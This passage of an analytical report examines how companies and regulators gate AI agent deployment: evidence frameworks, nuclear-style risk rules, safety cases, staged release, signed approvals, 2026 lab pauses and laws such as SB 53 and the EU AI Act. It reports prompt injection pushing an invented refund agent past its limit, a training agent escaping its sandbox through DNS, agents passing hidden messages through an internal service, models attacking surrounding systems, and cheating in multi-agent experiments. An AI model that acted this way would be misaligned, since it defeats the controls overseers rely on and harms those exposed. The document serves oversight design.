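R-BED, also by Srivastava, gives every claim one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. An invented refund agent shows how these statuses lead to a decision. Testers hid instructions in notes that the agent would read, and 3 of 20 notes led it to attempt a refund above its limit. That refuted the claim that a note could not override the refund policy. The testers then forced 25 attempts at oversized refunds. None went through, but the upper bound on the rate at which such refunds would go through was 13.7% (at 97.5% confidence),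 above the allowed maximum of 10%. The claim that the system would block them therefore stayed unresolved.

Engineers added a check on the server, outside the model. An independent reviewer forced 60 more attempts, and again none went through. This lowered the upper bound to 6.0%, which supported the claim. The rules still barred full deployment, because the operator had banned unauthorised refunds absolutely and had no evidence from realistic use that none would occur. The decision was "restrict", with the agent handling 5% of customer requests for 30 days.

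Under R-BED, limiting the release to 5% of customers would not have been enough. When a severe or irreversible harm is possible and the evidence about it is incomplete, a restricted release also needs a tested control outside the model that blocks that harm. Sending only 5% of customers to a dangerous agent reduces the number of people harmed, but each of those customers faces the same risk. R-BED is weaker on absolute bans. It does not state how much evidence would show that a system never breaks one, and no finite number of tests could show this. An operator should either restate the ban as a claim about ordinary software and prove it, or replace the ban with a maximum rate of violations.

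Srivastava's pilot framework for deciding whether a company may expand a trial has a separate check on expected losses. The check returns a code that begins with PASS, FAIL or INSUFFICIENT. A FAIL code means that the expected loss is too high or human reviewers cannot keep up, and the company must redesign the service. An INSUFFICIENT code normally extends the trial. The end of the code shows whether the check lacks inputs or a loss limit, the evidence comes from a different scale of use, or there is too little evidence.

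In one case, an earlier version of the framework's software approved an expansion using the plan's assumption that reviewers would catch 85% of bad payments, even though they had caught none of the 59 that testers planted. The corrected version uses the planned figure or the lower confidence bound on the measured one, whichever is worse.

The corrected version still checks whether the evidence applies before it checks the arithmetic, so it can recommend a longer trial for a design whose expected loss of about $828,000 a year is above the company's limit of $300,000. More trial data could not make that design acceptable. An operator should do the arithmetic first. It should also attach a deadline and a list of missing evidence to every "not yet", because otherwise a trial can become a permanent service that nobody approved. Srivastava tried the pilot framework on 12 real projects from a US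 government inventory, but only to sort them initially, and nobody has yet validated either scheme in practice.

### Combining risk numbers with other protection

Nuclear regulators have long weighed calculated risks against protections that no calculation captures. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies when the owner of a US plant wants to change the plant's approved design or operation. It sets out five principles, which the right-hand column applies to an invented operator that wants to raise its agent's refund limit from $100 to $200.

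| Principle | Question for the invented operator |
|---|---|
| The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption | Do payment and consumer laws allow it? |
| It is consistent with defence in depth | Do the spending program, the reviewer and the bank still protect customers separately? |
| It keeps sufficient safety margins | Is the largest possible daily loss still well below a serious one? |
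| Any increase in risk is small and fits the safety goals | How much does the expected number of incidents rise? |
| The owner monitors the effect | Will staff notice if wrong payments become more common? |

Only the fourth principle depends directly on a risk calculation. The NRC will usually consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage, without asking for the plant's total. If the change adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner also has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The guideline values for large releases of radioactive material are ten times lower.

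These increases are 1% and 10% of the figure for the whole plant. On the same scale, the invented operator, with its limit of 0.01 expected incidents a year, would not normally accept a change that added more than 0.001. If the higher refund limit raised the expected number from 0.004 to 0.006, the total would still be under 0.01, but the increase of 0.002 would be twice what the rule allows. The NRC also expects owners to track the combined effect of successive changes, so that many small increases do not add up unnoticed.

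The guide distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a risk figure, which explains why it includes the other four principles. Analysts can handle uncertain inputs by calculating with ranges, and an uncertain model by testing other reasonable assumptions. But they cannot calculate the effect of something they left out, such as poor management of the organisation. Separate layers of protection can still help when an accident has a cause they left out.

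The NRC describes its numerical boundaries as approximate and keeps some discretion near them, but it does not give plant owners the same discretion when they approve their own changes. An owner whose figures exceed the guidelines can only take the case to the regulator. AI companies mostly approve their own releases, so by this reasoning they should treat their limits as fixed.

The model suits updates better than first releases because it starts from an approved system whose risk is already known. Some of its details may change, since the NRC has proposed its most comprehensive revision of plant licensing in decades.

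### Safety cases

A safety case sets out in writing why someone believes that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a set of established facts, and an argument explains why the facts support the claim. A very short case for the invented agent might read:

| Part | Content |
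|---|---|
| Claim | In one year the agent will cause at most 0.01 expected serious incidents while handling up to 1 billion tasks |
| Argument | Expected incidents equal the number of tasks, times the failure rate, times the share of failures that cause an incident, and the operator has a limit or an upper bound for each |
| Evidence | A cap on tasks, 30 million clean tests, and trials of the spending program and the reviewer |

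Without the argument, a reader could not tell why the tests matter, since none of them involved a serious incident.

Reviewers then look for reasons the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. For example, the grader may have used the same faulty customer records as the agent, or the reviewer's trial may have taken place in an unusually quiet week. The operator can answer a defeater with new evidence, or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If it can do neither, the claim remains unresolved. The reviewers should be people who did not write the case, because its authors have a reason to stop looking for defeaters.

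In an example from Lee and colleagues' January 2026 template, an organisation considers its new system acceptable because the estimated risk score, 0.18, is below its risk threshold of 0.25. The example does not state what the score measures, over what period, or how uncertain it is. Suppose the score is the share of tests in which the system did something harmful. If 18 of 100 tests failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 25.5%, so the right answer is "not yet". If 36 of 200 failed, the score is the same but the upper bound is about 23%, so the system passes. Even then, someone has to justify a threshold that allows harm in a quarter of uses.

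Elsewhere Lee and colleagues ask for what this example omits, including confidence intervals and reasons for the chosen threshold. But their case study, in which a government office used GPT-4o to replace one of two people assessing bids for contracts, has a similar weakness. In trials on 200 made-up bids, the inconsistency between the two assessments was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two people. The case study allows a difference of up to 5% between these rates. If that means percentage points, inconsistency could have risen from 3% to 8% and the system would still have passed. Agreement between assessors also does not show that either is right.

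### Are frontier safety cases written too late?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that writers on frontier AI have borrowed the safety case from older industries without the work that made it useful. In nuclear power or aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. Much of the work on frontier AI instead treats the safety case as an argument for release that developers write after the model is finished.

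Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They also found a published framework that leaves out the argument connecting its evidence to its claim about cyberattacks. Their own sketch covers two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and one that hides its real aims. For each, it sets out what developers should do during development, at release and afterwards.

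They concede that existing model evaluations are rigorous, and they expect many of the older industries' numerical methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They also acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive detailed safety requirements.

The strongest reply to this criticism comes from Lee and colleagues, who wrote before it appeared. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so they can list its hazards in advance, but AI developers train a model towards a simple objective and find out afterwards what it can do. The argument for an AI system therefore has to rely more on evidence from testing the finished model than it would for an aircraft.

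This is why late evidence matters so much for AI, but developers should still start gathering evidence early. A developer that cannot foresee a model's abilities has more reason to record its choices of training data and methods as it makes them, and to decide beforehand which findings would stop the work. OpenAI's proposal is a step in this direction because it would require safety documentation before a training run could continue. The hypothetical operator did not train its model, so it has to ask the developer for those records and count any it cannot get as missing evidence.

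### Widening use in stages

An operator that cannot run 30 million tests can start with a small service and use each clean stage to justify a larger one. The number of tasks a stage may include is

permitted tasks = accepted incidents / (upper bound on the failure rate × share of failures that cause an incident)

The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n tasks with no failures. For the invented service, the formula becomes 0.01 / (3/n × 0.0001), or about 33n, so each stage with no failures allows the next to be about 33 times as large.

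| Clean evidence so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks permitted next |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million tasks | 1 in 333,000 | 33 million |
| 33 million tasks | 1 in 11 million | About 1 billion |

If the agent takes one forbidden action in the 33 million tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 7 million, which still permits 700 million tasks. But an agent that only just meets the limit of 1 in 10 million has about a 4% chance of completing that stage without a failure, so the operator should expect to reach a billion tasks quickly only if its agent is much better than the limit.

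The calculation is valid only if the operator notices every failure. In a laboratory test, a grader checks each result, but a customer who receives too much money has little reason to report it. The operator should compare a random sample of payments with independent records and allow time for complaints to arrive before concluding that a stage had no failures.

It also assumes that use stays the same. Volunteers and staff may ask for simpler things than other customers do, and thieves may ignore a service until it is large enough to be worth attacking. Choosing early customers at random helps with the first problem but not the second.

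Growth can also weaken the controls. In an invented example in the pilot framework, Srivastava considers a refund service in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each one that gets through costs $200. Staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year even without reviews, which is below the company's limit of $300,000. At 1,644 cases a day, the company would have to stop 75% of unsafe actions to stay below the limit, but its reviewers see just over a third of the cases and stop only 31% of unsafe actions. A successful trial at the lower volume would not have revealed this shortfall. At each stage, the invented operator should therefore remeasure the share of forbidden actions that leads to an incident.

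If the true share is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, each stage permits only 3.3 times as many tasks as the one before, so getting from 30,000 tests to a billion tasks would take nine stages instead of three.

Each of the three upper bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 15%. For an agent that never changes, the chance is closer to 5%, because an agent bad enough to make the first bound too low would almost certainly fail during the first million tasks. The 15% figure applies if the agent or its users may change between stages.

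Each stage also has its own allowance of 0.01 expected incidents, which adds up to 0.03. If the operator accepts only 0.01 for the whole year, it has to divide that among the stages. Both corrections make the steps smaller, so the operator needs more tests before release to reach a billion tasks in three stages:

| What the operator requires | Clean tests before release |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence and 0.01 incidents for each stage | 27,000 |
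| 95% confidence in all three bounds together | 69,000 |
| 0.01 incidents for all stages together | 730,000 |
| Both totals | 1.9 million |

Even the last figure is about a sixteenth of the 30 million tests needed without stages. The operator saves those tests by collecting evidence from real customers, who are harmed if the agent is bad. At its upper bound, the agent would take about 100 forbidden actions in every stage. That may be tolerable if the actions are refunds that a bank can recover, but not if a single one would cause unacceptable harm.

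### When evidence expires

Staged release also depends on the model staying the same. If the developer replaces it after the second stage, the 33 million clean tasks are evidence about a system the operator no longer uses. But discarding all the evidence after every change would make updates, including safety fixes, almost impossible.

R-BED's answer is to record which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part:

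| How much the evidence relies on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing permission until a set deadline, but not any expansion of it. If the evidence for a claim is invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again.

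The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on a language model. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, one sentence in the instructions accounted for most of a large rise in cheating. Under R-BED's default table, such an edit could count as a patch with no effect. Srivastava also acknowledges that the table does not cover the combined effect of many small patches. It would be safer for the invented operator to rerun a fixed set of tests after any change to the model or its instructions, and to classify the change by the results.

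| Change to the invented service | Evidence it cancels | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | The failure rate, including all clean stages | The proof about the spending program |
| The agent gets a tool for closing accounts | The failure rate and the risk model | The proof, if the new tool cannot make payments |
| Business customers join | The failure rate for the new mix of users | The failure rate for existing customers |
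| The refund limit rises to $200 | The proof and the estimate of harm | Tests of tasks that the limit does not affect |
| The same reviewers handle twice as many cases | The share of failures that cause an incident | The failure rate |

Under the pilot framework, evidence may carry over to as much as six times the daily volume if someone has stated and tested the reasons for expecting it to. It never carries over to an agent with more authority or less human supervision. The sixfold cap is a policy choice without data behind it, but it is a reason for caution about the 33-fold steps above, and an operator could grow more slowly than the formula permits.

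Lee and colleagues suggest showing that an update causes no statistically significant decline. That test is too weak to justify applying the old version's evidence about rare failures to the new one. If the old version had no failures in 30,000 tests and the new one had three, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level, but the new version could still be failing as often as once in 3,900 tasks. The operator should require evidence that any increase in the failure rate is below a stated amount, and should decide "not yet" if the comparison is too small to show this.

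Deciding which changes need a new approval is also a problem for nuclear plants. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a guide in June that endorses a risk-informed alternative to the agency's existing criteria for evaluating plant changes.

Evidence should also expire when nobody has knowingly changed anything, because the behavior of customers and fraudsters can still change. R-BED suggests that permissions last at most 90 days where the possible harm is severe and the controls or evidence are weak, and up to a year otherwise. Under the pilot framework, tests of controls no longer count once they are more than 180 days old, and a newer failure cancels an older pass. These periods are defaults that an operator would have to justify for its own service.

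The operator needs a fallback for when a permission expires. It can keep the last approved version ready to run, provided that version's tools and users still match the evidence, or have human staff handle refunds until the new evidence is complete. Without a fallback, switching the agent off would leave customers without refunds, and managers would be under pressure to keep it running after its permission expired.

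## Making the gate binding inside a company

Suppose the evidence about the invented agent supports only the answer "not yet". Customers will be waiting on the planned launch day, and the managers who want to launch may outrank the people who ran the tests. The decision to wait will hold only if the company has arranged beforehand to make it binding.

| Arrangement | What the invented operator could do | What it prevents |
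|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before the results | File the failure limit, the number of tests and the grader's instructions before the first test | Managers choosing a limit that the agent happens to meet |
| Someone who can refuse | Give the decision to a safety officer outside the product team, and let only the board overrule it, in writing | Managers treating a refusal as advice |
| No way around the check | Apply it to staff trials, pilots and urgent repairs as well as launches | A "trial" that serves real customers for months |
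| A record of exceptions | Log who allowed each one, why, and when it ends | Exceptions becoming normal practice unnoticed |
| Automatic stops | Halt all payments once unauthorised, unrecovered payments reach a set amount | Staff debating while the agent keeps paying |
| No loosening under deadline | Apply a weaker limit only to agents that nobody has started to test | Managers changing the limit to suit a finished agent |

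An officer will rarely block a launch if their bonus depends on it or their manager can dismiss them for delaying it. More people should also have the power to stop the agent than to start it. Any engineer on duty could halt the hypothetical refund agent, but restarting it would require two named people, because a careless restart could send money to thieves, which is worse than the delay to some refunds from a needless halt.

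The last arrangement is hard to get right because some rules ought to change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The early company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development but also let the companies make revisions as they learn more.

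OpenAI's April 2025 version of the framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if the AI landscape shifts dramatically. According to AINews, OpenAI must first confirm that the shift is real, disclose the adjustment, ensure that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and none requires a waiting period. A company could apply stricter rules immediately but weaker rules only to its next system, so that loosening a rule just before a launch would not make that launch easier.

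### Enforcing an approval in software

A company can enforce part of this in software by configuring its computers to run only approved versions of the agent. The method uses two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can create and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

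For the invented service, an approval could work like this:

1. Engineers list everything they control that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and spending program.
2. A program calculates one fingerprint from the list and all the files on it.
3. Evaluators test exactly that configuration and file the results under its fingerprint.
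4. If the evidence meets the standard, the safety officer signs a short statement that gives the fingerprint, the permitted users, the highest number of tasks and an expiry date.
5. The serving system, which runs the agent for customers, recalculates the fingerprint before it starts the agent and every few minutes afterwards. It refuses to run the agent if the fingerprint differs, the signature is invalid, the approval has expired or the agent has reached its task limit.
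6. The payment system makes its own check for a valid approval before it accepts an instruction, so a copy of the agent on some other computer cannot pay anyone.

If an engineer adds even one sentence to the agent's instructions, the fingerprint changes and the new version will not start until the officer signs it. The approved version keeps running in the meantime. Vaid's experiments showed that even a change this small should be checked.

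The fingerprint covers only what the operator holds. An operator that rents its model from another company sees the model's name but not its weights, and the name could stay the same after an update. The operator would need a contract that fixes the version, and daily test requests, which might reveal an unannounced change. The agent's memory also changes by the minute, so the officer has to approve the rules for what may enter it rather than its contents.

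An administrator who can edit the serving system could remove the check. OpenAI lists approval by several people and detailed logging among its controls on access to the weights of unreleased models. The operator could use the same controls to protect its signing key and serving system. It could also try to start an unapproved version each week to confirm that the system blocks it. These measures do not improve the evidence. A valid signature shows who approved a configuration, but the officer may still have been wrong to approve it.

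OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a related system that the company has built for its research computers. This central system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay arises because this software stores recent permission checks for a short time.

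If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed, and it prevents anyone from keeping a job running by disabling the system that would stop it. A permission that someone can withdraw is still weaker than an approval tied to one tested configuration, but the same checkpoint could enforce both.

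### Who can refuse at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it still judged its Astra model by the existing thresholds.

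In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model may move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees them.

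Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more information before a final review. So although OpenAI's leaders can overrule the advisers, the committee can still stop a release. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the committee is, because they don't know how many doubtful releases it approved.

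*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) compares the three companies' rules as they stood that year. Anthropic's policy provided for escalating high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Google DeepMind's framework required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, and gave its AGI Safety Council and two other bodies as examples. Because these were only examples, a reader could not tell whose refusal would be final. The invented operator should name one body and a substitute for when that body cannot meet.

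Numbers play a limited part in these decisions. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. But the final determination "reflects a holistic judgment", and the rules for accepting risk set no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. The 2025 assessment of company frameworks gave one developer 3% for defining its risk tolerance because of the same gap.

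Two other rules in the framework do limit OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, so uncertainty leads to stronger safeguards. It also has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might fail. An operator could make its approvals expire automatically when any of those conditions occurs.

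### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI first applied its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, to Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

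By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

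The threshold existed before anyone tested Astra, and it led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. The April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the company's release plans. The framework had this effect even though OpenAI considered its original version out of date.

The condition for release was much less exact. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from criminals using Astra and from Astra acting without authorisation. OpenAI reported these results:

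| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI's post does not give the scores Astra needed. A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves 8.5% of requests unrefused. If each try independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting help within eight tries. Separate filters and user monitoring reduce that chance, so the real risk depends on how well all the safeguards work together. The 0% is hard to interpret because the post does not give the number of tests. With 30 tests, the upper bound on the rate would be about 10%, and with 3,000 it would be about 0.1%.

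OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". A few days can reveal common faults but not rare ones. The restriction on what users could do was more important, as OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

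According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took the stronger step of deactivating another model, which was unreleased and had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What started and ended the pauses of 2026

| What stopped | What triggered it | What ended it | Was either fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Engineers approved each kind of job separately under stricter controls | No, OpenAI wrote the new requirements over the following weeks |
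| Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Only the threshold for Astra |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements were in place | OpenAI set the requirements during the pause |
| Release of Astra, until 3 September | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | The trigger was, but the condition for release was general |
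| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | An investigation, and two further independent barriers | OpenAI had a rule for pausing suspicious activity, but it did not cover so wide a pause |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, from November | No incident, but a wish to improve security and alignment | Still in force in early December | The minimum length of six weeks |
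| General release of new advanced Anthropic models, from November | Safeguards needed to catch up | Still in force in early December | The aim, in general terms |
| Anthropic's use of a new frontier model in research on its successors | Completion of the model's training | 14 days pass | Both |

In the September incident, an agent in training that should have had no internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot while working on a search task. It sent them through DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and people began investigating 3 minutes later, but they stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

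A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule applied to the September alert, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours. The 35-second limit in Control Room starts only when someone orders a stop, so it does not limit the wait for that order. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically, without waiting for a decision, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

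The invented service handles about 32 tasks a second. Suppose a faulty update makes its agent take a forbidden action in 1 task in 1,000:

| Time until the agent stops | Tasks handled | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1,100 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 57,000 | 57 |
| 2.5 hours | 285,000 | 285 |

Even the looser of the operator's two limits allows only 100 forbidden actions a year, so one slow decision could use up nearly three years' allowance. For breaches that a program can recognise reliably, the operator should let the program stop the agent before people investigate.

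In both the July and the September incidents, the model got out through an ordinary supporting service. In July this was an internal service for downloading software components, and the agents left messages for one another in its files and reached the internet through it. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the July attack. A gate placed only before public release would therefore have protected customers but would not have covered the research jobs that did the damage.

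OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training or evaluation job that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such jobs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company under pressure to save money could easily reintroduce exemptions, so any exemption should be entered in the record of exceptions.

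The pauses also show that companies find it easier to say in advance what would make them stop than what would let them resume, partly because the right repair depends on what broke. But a company can decide beforehand who may end a pause and what evidence they need. The hypothetical operator could require a known cause, a replay in which the repaired system blocks the original failure, and a search for similar routes to failure by people who did not make the repair. If nobody can find the cause, the system stays off or returns with fewer permissions.

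OpenAI has begun to write such requirements for training. In September, it published initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents, and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so at that point no training run had to wait for one.

Anthropic's measures are more cautious in that the company delayed training without waiting for an incident, but they are also easier to change. Amodei describes them as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". A six-week minimum prevents an early restart, but the necessary work may not be finished by then. The 14-day wait is the easiest measure to check, since anyone with the dates can tell whether the company kept to it. It gives staff time to find problems, but there is no specified finding that would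 extend it.

Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that companies can build it safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This strong promise depends on people changing their minds when they have a commercial reason not to. It would bind Anthropic more firmly if the company published which test results or incidents would be grounds for stopping.

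### Internal use and objections from staff

A powerful model needs a gate even if the company keeps it for its own staff instead of releasing it. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A model deployed internally at OpenAI can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so the evidence has to cover what the model might do to the company's own systems.

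Employees who work with a model may know of failures that the tests missed, so a company needs a way for them to report those failures before it decides whether to deploy. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. The invented operator could let any tester attach a written objection to the approval request. The safety officer would have to answer the objection before signing, and the board would receive both.

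## Making the gate binding by law and outside review

A company that sets its own deployment rules can also change them, and the customers who would be harmed have no say. A law can limit this freedom, though how much depends on the law's form.

| Legal form | What the invented operator would have to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to publish and follow one's own framework | Publish its limit of 1 forbidden action in 10 million tasks and keep to it | The operator could have published a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
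| A duty to meet a set standard | Show that the agent meets a limit chosen by a regulator | The regulator may choose the wrong limit or the wrong test |
| Approval before release | Wait until a regulator accepts the evidence | The regulator may be slow, or too easily persuaded |
| Liability afterwards | Compensate customers who lose money | The operator may be unable to pay for a very large loss |

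Under liability, no regulator has to judge the evidence in advance, and companies have a reason to look for dangers that nobody else has thought of. But liability works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of ten times its cost.

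### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

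SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the developer decide what the framework says. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It could apparently find that a model exceeds the framework's threshold, raise the threshold, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The invented operator rents its model instead of training one, so the act does not cover it.

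The act's supporters see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check what they say.

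Carnegie's main finding is that much depends on California's early choices in applying the act, such as which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials rank incident reports by urgency. The level of detail probably matters most for a deployment gate, because a company can hardly break a promise to keep risk "acceptable" unless it also publishes a number and a test. Ziosi also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a way to address the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

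The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act sets no maximum failure rate or probability of harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. A company that signs it agrees to define in advance how much of each systemic risk it would accept, to hold back a model that exceeds this limit, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. The company proposes the standard, as in California, but an EU regulator can challenge it.

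Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it uses this power only after release.

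Some of these duties are still unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems better than the general-purpose models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that relying on this wording alone could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, and notes that the Code's commitments are meant to be interpreted by their purpose. A company's lawyers may prefer the narrower, literal reading until a court rules on it.

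Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get permission before deploying an AI system. China comes closer. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, which in practice happens before launch.

A revised EU directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, also makes producers of software, including AI, liable for defects even if they were not negligent. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer of the invented service whose refund went to a stranger would have to claim under another law.

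### The bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Closest legal form | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A company's own framework, checked by outsiders, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
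| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A standard set by the government, plus liability | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

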